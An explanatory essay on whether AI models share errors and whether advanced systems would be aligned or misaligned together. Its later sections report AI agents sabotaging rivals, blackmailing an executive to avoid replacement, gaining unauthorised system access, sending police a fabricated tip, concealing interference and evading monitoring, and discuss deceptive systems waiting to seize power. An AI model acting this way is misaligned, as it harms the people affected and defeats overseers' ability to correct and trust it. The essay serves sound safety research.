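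In one study, nine AI models judged whether written answers from 39 models were right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and the correlation between resemblance and marks averaged 0.84. This was partly because better models also resemble the judges more, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after accounting for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test.

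A model also learns less from a similar model. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend has continued, AI judges are becoming less independent just as people find it harder to spot the errors. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a person overseeing several AI agents may be unable to tell shared failure from real agreement, because in both cases the agents all confidently report the same conclusion.

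Averaging several models' forecasts can reduce error because independent errors partly cancel. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the model's probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. If the models' errors are about equally large, averaging three forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + 2ρ)/3, where ρ is the average correlation. With ρ at 0.77, averaging reduces the variance by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

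Spiro compares these correlations with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters, but that range comes from other research. Spiro's error measure also produces some correlation by itself. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would be identical on each question. But surprising events can't explain all of the correlation, because the models' average squared error was 0.16 to 0.18, against 0.08 for the Metaculus community, so they missed much that people foresaw. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance of a yes.

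### Agents that grow alike

Models can also become more alike by working together. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that each give a score and an explanation, see the group's views or a summary of them, and then score again. In the basic set-up, every agent was a copy of one model with a different role, such as checking code for security or readability. Over successive rounds, the agents' scores moved closer together and their average moved towards one end of the scale, changing less and less.

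A good discussion should do some of this, so Ganesh and colleagues also looked for harm. In a programming task, teams wrote code with fewer security flaws overall, but certain kinds of flaw became more common. In a hiring task, the researchers told one agent to favour candidates along stereotypical lines. Its bias spread to the other agents and remained after the researchers removed that agent. When agents reviewed 1,950 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, they favoured some research areas over others, and the gap widened from round to round.

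Ganesh and colleagues then tried two obvious remedies, resampling the agents' answers and building teams from different model families. Neither reliably prevented the harm. Their experiments used recent open models, including DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, so the result isn't limited to older systems.

AI tools don't make everything more uniform. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 Kaggle data-science contests between 2019 and 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, the wording of the code became more alike. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a random seed used the number 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. But Burtch found no sign that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged. Contestants probably still chose the method themselves and left details such as the seed to the AI assistant. Competing against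 one another also gave them a strong reason to be different, so the result may not carry over to ordinary office work.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, by Gorecki and Hardt, likewise reports a mixed result. The 50 language models it studied were similar, but varying the prompt produced some diversity.

### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

All these measurements compare models with a hypothetical set of independent ones, so the result depends on how researchers define independence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes this objection, which is notable because Nikhil Garg co-wrote the study of 350 models and Manish Raghavan co-wrote the paper on the hiring theorem.

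Suppose half the questions in a test are so easy that every model gets them right, and the other half are so hard that each model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Every model then scores 75%. Based on accuracy alone, two models should both be right or both be wrong on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of questions. They actually match on all the easy questions and half the hard ones, which is 75% of the test. Their error consistency is therefore 0.33, even though they answer the hard questions independently.

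In one experiment, Jo and colleagues therefore allowed for difficulty, using a method that psychologists apply to human exams. They modelled the chance that model j is right on item i as

P = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Each answer option counted as an item, so the method could also recognise an unusually tempting wrong answer. They fitted this to the Helm and Hugging Face data, subtracted the predicted results from the real ones and calculated the correlations in what remained.

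When they treated all items as equally difficult, the models appeared strongly correlated, much as in the earlier studies. When they let difficulty vary, most correlations shrank, and some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty and found models only slightly more similar on harder questions, but they were testing whether difficulty explained why similarity rose with accuracy, and they didn't give each answer option its own difficulty.

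The difficulties are estimated from the models' answers, so a question looks hard if every model has learned the same falsehood. This result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that there was little monoculture to begin with.

Jo and colleagues' other experiment shows how badly the method can miss similarity when all the models are alike. They trained 57 small models on the same data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest were neural networks and simple linear models. When they analysed the forests alone, the method found almost no correlation among them, although they had all learned in the same way. It counted the cases that the forests tended to get wrong as difficult. As Jo and colleagues added the other kinds of model, some of these cases proved easy for them, and the method began to detect the forests'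 similarity. The same thing happened on Helm when they began with OpenAI's models and gradually added those of other companies.

Jo and colleagues can't tell whether Helm's models as a whole are nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or so similar that their similarity doesn't show up. The Hugging Face data are clearer. When Jo and colleagues described each model by two abilities instead of one, the models formed two clusters. The clusters roughly matched the models' developers and families, rather than their overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. So there is probably some real monoculture on Hugging Face.

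No statistical method can fully settle this question. Jo and colleagues prove that a statistical model with enough hidden factors can make any pattern of answers look independent. So researchers have to decide which explanations they will accept before they look at the correlations.

If someone relies on three models and all three give the same wrong dose of a drug, the patient is harmed whether the question was hard or the models learned from the same bad web page. But the cause matters for choosing a remedy. Using a more varied set of models can help when the models have learned the same falsehood, but may not help at all when the question is hard for any system.

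### Architecture, data or accuracy?

The strongest evidence for a cause of shared errors concerns shared weights. Models with a common base agree more, and the Hugging Face clusters reflect their origins. The effect of training data is harder to measure. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses the case in which several lenders or employers train separate models on one dataset. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual background. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants contains nobody from this group with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, every model may reject the group's members, because the data contain no evidence that they are qualified. With 5,000 past applicants, the probability of missing the group falls to about 0.7%.

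Training more models on the same 1,000 people would not help in that case. It can help when an error depends only on the random seed. If a model has a 20% chance of misjudging an applicant, three models trained with independent seeds will all misjudge that applicant 0.8% of the time. Before paying for a second model, a lender therefore needs to know whether its errors come from the data or from chance in training.

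In both large studies, models' mistakes are more alike when the models are more accurate, but nobody has established why. The only questions better models get wrong may be those that are hard for all models. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models may choose the same ones. Mistakes in an answer key would also make errors look shared, since good models would choose the same right answer and be marked wrong for it. Better models may also really be converging, which would fit Huh and colleagues' evidence that they become more alike internally.

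The evidence that architecture is a separate cause of shared mistakes is weak. In Jo and colleagues' income experiment, the forests resembled one another more than the other models did, although all the models had learned from the same data. A learning method can therefore produce its own pattern of mistakes. But a random forest differs from a neural network much more than one language model differs from another. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching from a transformer to Mamba may not be enough to make a model's mistakes more varied. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had similarly found that replacing Llama with Mamba changed test losses much less than replacing the training text did. Spiro lists shared data, training on human feedback and the transformer design as possible causes of the correlated forecasts, but cannot separate their effects.

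A better experiment would be to train transformers and other networks to the same accuracy, on both the same and different texts, and compare their wrong answers. None of these studies of language models did that. Until someone does, a company that wants an independent check can't assume that a different supplier or design will provide one, but it can test how often two models fail together on its own cases. Public leaderboards already have the answers needed for a rougher version of this test, and Kim and colleagues urge the people who run them to track correlated errors.

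## If advanced AI systems are built alike, will they be aligned or misaligned together?

Two models that reject the same good job applicant share an error. It would be much worse if every advanced AI system shared a misaligned aim, such as avoiding human correction. Nobody can test systems that don't exist yet, so predictions about them depend partly on how closely those systems will resemble today's.

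The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that advanced AI systems might closely resemble existing ones. He thought people could plausibly build human-level AI without any new insight into how intelligence works. They might combine a large neural network that makes quick judgements with simple additions such as memory and attention, and train the whole system with some form of reinforcement learning. Christiano called making such a system safe "prosaic" AI alignment. If he was right, researchers could already experiment on small versions of the systems they were worried about, and had no reason to wait for a discovery that would clarify the problem.

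His premise has held up well, since the strongest models of 2026 are large networks trained first on text and then with reinforcement learning. But safety research carries over only if methods that work on one model still work on more capable ones. A shared design makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and researchers have no scaling law for behaviour that they could use to predict when a method will stop working.

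### Hubinger's argument

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, expected advanced AI systems to be very similar to one another during takeoff, the period in which AI becomes far more capable than people. His reasons were mainly economic.

Training a large model takes far more computation than running it. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and generating one token takes about 2N. The computation used for training could therefore generate

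6ND / 2N = 3D

tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion, enough for about 14,000 copies to write 100 tokens a second for a year. So a company that can afford to train an advanced system can also afford to run a great many copies, and fine-tuning those copies for new jobs costs much less than training another system.

Most other organisations would buy or license the first system. A government that didn't want to depend on a foreign one might train its own, but it would copy the method that had already worked because a failed training run would be so expensive. Developers would also build successors with the first system's help or from its weights, and so pass on its aims. Smaller and more reckless groups might catch up eventually, but Hubinger expected the leading systems to be far ahead by then.

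He concluded that advanced systems would all be aligned, or misaligned, to about the same degree. Suppose five companies each build one system, and each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned. I invented these figures to illustrate the effect of building systems alike.

| Outcome | Five independent systems | Five systems that share the same fate |
|---|---|---|
| all aligned | 59% | 90% |
| some aligned, some misaligned | 41% | 0% |
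| all misaligned | 0.001% | 10% |

If advanced AI systems are built alike, it is more likely that all of them are safe, but also far more likely that none are. A mix of safe and unsafe systems becomes unlikely, and most of Hubinger's predictions follow from that. People with aligned AI systems would not have to fight or bargain with misaligned ones, and similar systems would find it easy to cooperate. There would be fewer warning signs, because deceptive systems could all wait and then act at the same moment. The first advanced system would largely determine whether later ones are aligned, because they would probably share its aims. These predictions do not depend on progress being fast or one company dominating.

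### Alike in what?

One commenter on the post objected that "homogeneous" means little unless people say what the systems have in common. The commenter expected systems to share learning algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning data, and thought alignment depended a good deal on fine-tuning. They also expected most systems to end up aligned because people would work to make them so, not because the algorithms matched.

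Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does, and a model that already has its own aim will keep it. When pressed, he said this applied to systems that coherently pursue an aim, and that he was fairly uncertain about it.

The later experiments on emergent misalignment count against part of his reply, because a little fine-tuning on insecure code changed the model's behaviour well beyond coding. But the "toxic persona" that this training strengthened was already present in the original model. Companies that train on similar text may all start with similar personas, which is closer to what Hubinger had in mind.

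Another commenter supported him by comparing AI systems with fighter planes. In the First World War, nearly all fighters were cloth-covered biplanes. By the Second, they were metal monoplanes with stronger engines, and the German Me 109, the British Spitfire and the Japanese Zero differed only in details. Air forces quickly retire a design that loses, so rivals end up with similar machines. Similarly, a Chinese language model might have 50% more weights than an American one and more Chinese text in its training data, but otherwise be much the same.

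Others replied that the Manhattan Project developed two quite different atomic bombs that both worked, and that planes look much less uniform when the comparison includes all vehicles. A bigger weakness of the analogy is that a Spitfire and an Me 109 flew in much the same way but fought on opposite sides. Knowing the design helped a pilot predict how fast an enemy plane could turn, but not whom it would attack. Likewise, knowing that AI systems share an architecture may be more useful for predicting what they can do than what they will try to do.

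### Would similar systems cooperate?

The commenter who asked "homogeneous in what?" also pointed out that people are built much alike and still fight. Even exact copies can have opposed interests if each wants something for itself or its own user. Hubinger accepted that AI systems would have some preferences of this kind, but he thought the worst conflicts would be between misaligned AI and people with aligned AI, and he didn't expect aligned and misaligned AI to exist at the same time.

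A further comment suggested that systems with the same architecture might find it easier to check one another's intentions and keep agreements. But they could also make more believable threats, which might make a failed negotiation more destructive.

A 2026 experiment supports the doubts about cooperation. The Japanese news site ITmedia, in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, describes how several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and for credit on their tasks. Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent, and the testers also saw behaviour that made another agent's evaluation worse. The experiment shows that a common origin is not enough to make agents cooperate when their tasks put them in competition, but it was designed to bring out bad conduct, so it doesn't measure how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

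### Would there be warnings?

Hubinger counted something as a warning only if a deployed model did obvious harm in the real world, so a fault that researchers found in a laboratory would not qualify. He expected no warning for deception. His main critic used a looser definition and thought a warning could arise in several ways. A deceptive system might be too incompetent to avoid being caught, or it might take a risk because its developers were about to replace it. People or another AI system might also expose it. The critic thought that similarity between systems would rule out only exposure by another AI system.

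Someone else defended Hubinger with the example of a ship's captain who suspects the crew of planning a mutiny. The captain may get no warning, because sensible mutineers keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. If AI systems learn to deceive people and judge their chances of winning before they can seize power, their first attempt could succeed even though every ability had grown gradually.

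The critic then gave rough probabilities, assuming that progress would be smooth and that nobody would have solved the problem by the time systems could cause the harm in question.

| Kind of warning | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| minor damage | a cleaning robot knowingly sweeps dust under a rug | 95% |
| something comparable to a crime | a system that runs a company embezzles money | 90% |
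| major damage | a system blows up a building and hides the plan from its users | 60% |
| a failed attempt to take over the world | | 20% |

There have now been some minor warnings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had given them access. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to create and carry out example tasks on web pages, found a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip. The tip was classed as spam and never reached the investigators.

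These incidents suggest that developers will see a good deal of misaligned behaviour before it becomes catastrophic, but they are not good evidence against Hubinger's narrower claim about systems that deliberately hide their aims. If such systems existed and were waiting to act, developers would see nothing unusual, so a lack of incidents can't show whether the claim is true either.

Warnings are useful only if developers act on them. The critic argued that feedback from early systems should lead to better later ones, in which case alignment would change over time. Hubinger, however, expected many organisations to keep copying methods with known safety problems.

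Anthropic's record supports both outcomes. In 2025, researchers put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it faced replacement, and in one version of the test it tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. In May 2026, according to Exame, Anthropic described changes to its training and reported that several later models had never attempted blackmail in the original test. The company warned that the models might have learned about the test beforehand. Other faults have lasted longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the unauthorised access partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that the company had already reported both in earlier models.

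### Do larger models behave more alike?

A later post on the same forum, by a participant in a research programme who had Hubinger as a mentor, looked for technical reasons to expect likeness. It began with a standard way of splitting a model's average squared error:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

To calculate bias and variance, researchers train many networks on different samples of data. Bias is the gap between the networks' average prediction and the truth. Variance is how widely their predictions scatter around that average, and noise is the part of the error that no model could predict.

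Suppose the right answer is 6. Three small networks predict 3, 5 and 7, and three large ones predict 4.9, 5 and 5.1. Both groups average 5, so both have a bias of −1. The variance is about 2.7 for the small networks and less than 0.01 for the large ones, so the large networks all make nearly the same error.

Several papers from 2020 and 2021 found that variance rises with a network's size, peaks and then falls. The post cited this as a sign that larger models behave more alike. It also cited evidence that neural networks favour simple solutions even before training, which would make starting weights and settings matter less. Hubinger had made a similar argument in the discussion. He expected misaligned aims to be simpler substitutes for what developers wanted, so separate training runs would tend to produce the same ones.

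The post left open whether the results held for other architectures and tasks, and how small the remaining variance had to be before it stopped mattering for safety. Variance is an average over ordinary test questions, so it can be low even when networks differ widely on unusual ones. Thomas McCoy's copies of BERT, for example, differed widely only on an unusual kind of sentence, and misalignment is likely to appear in unusual situations too. The networks in the variance results also learned the same task in the same way, whereas companies use different data and methods after pretraining.

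Anthropic researchers have since applied the same split to repeated attempts by one model. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) explains that they found a model's failures become more scattered as tasks get harder. They predict that future AI will more often cause accidents than consistently pursue a misaligned aim. If they are right, thousands of copies of a model would share a failure rate but fail at different times, which is less dangerous than acting together. Kinne objects that the method needs tasks with a known right answer, so it can't assess how a model behaves in open-ended work, which causes most of the worry.

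### How differently do similar models behave?

The most direct evidence on conduct comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They tested 13 leading language models on 29 tasks and combined the results into one score:

risk = M × C × E.

M measures misaligned motives, such as protecting itself or flattering users. C measures abilities that could do harm, such as hacking, and E measures how well the model evades monitoring. Multiplying them reflects the assumption that a system is dangerous only if it has all three. A model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would have a risk of 0.12, and halving any one score would halve the risk to 0.06.

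The 13 models' scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, and ability alone did not explain the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but Gemini did more to evade monitoring and failed more often in simulations of dangerous situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising its circumstances, including when someone was monitoring it, but seldom acted on that knowledge.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their architectures, so these comparisons can't rule out a difference in design. The results for Alibaba's Qwen models are more useful because Huang and colleagues tested two changes that left the layout of the network alone. Switching on written reasoning in the same models raised scores for misaligned motives by roughly a fifth to a third, in one case from 0.29 to 0.39. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to correct its worst motives. Its failure rate in the simulations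 fell from 32% to 25%, while its average on five general tests dropped by only half a point.

The models had some faults in common, as Hubinger would expect. Many scored around 0.5 or higher for flattering users and for favouring the interests of AI. Huang and colleagues think this is mostly a side effect of training models on human approval and on text written by other AI systems. If so, models from different companies could share these faults because they were trained in similar ways on similar data, even if their architectures differed.

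Across the 13 models, the risk score had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate in 400 simulated cases. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.95. For individual models in particular scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. The prompts also pushed the models towards misbehaving. In one case, the instructions told the agent to keep a hidden copy of a piece of malware, so an agent that failed the test was partly following instructions.

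Other tests have similar problems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes models that sabotaged code, helped with fraud, mislabelled data or coached whistleblowers. In one research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. The researchers warn against using the results to rank models for safety, because they chose scenarios in which models failed and ran each model only 20 times.

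Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 earlier studies and judged that none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. They called loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the level of risk. There is therefore good evidence that similar models behave differently in artificial tests, but it is much less certain that they do in real use.

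### Can outsiders vouch for even one developer?

To know whether AI systems are aligned or misaligned together, we would first need to know whether any one of them is aligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 attempts to assess this for the company's own models, chiefly Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company's previous rating, in February, was "very low".

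Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its new models, partly because of its experience with earlier ones. This reasoning relies on the models being alike. Anthropic also cites tests of the new models and experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment. But it lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide.

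METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their agreement will therefore be weaker evidence of low risk as the models become more capable, even if the models' alignment stays the same.

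The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to rely on. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Access to more of a company's data reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

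Even a developer with complete access can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work for cases of unauthorised access and found three. It had overlooked a set of records containing a fourth, which was discovered while staff were assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

To test Hubinger's prediction, evaluators would need this kind of access at several companies at once and would need to run the same tests at each. METR took a step in that direction with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.
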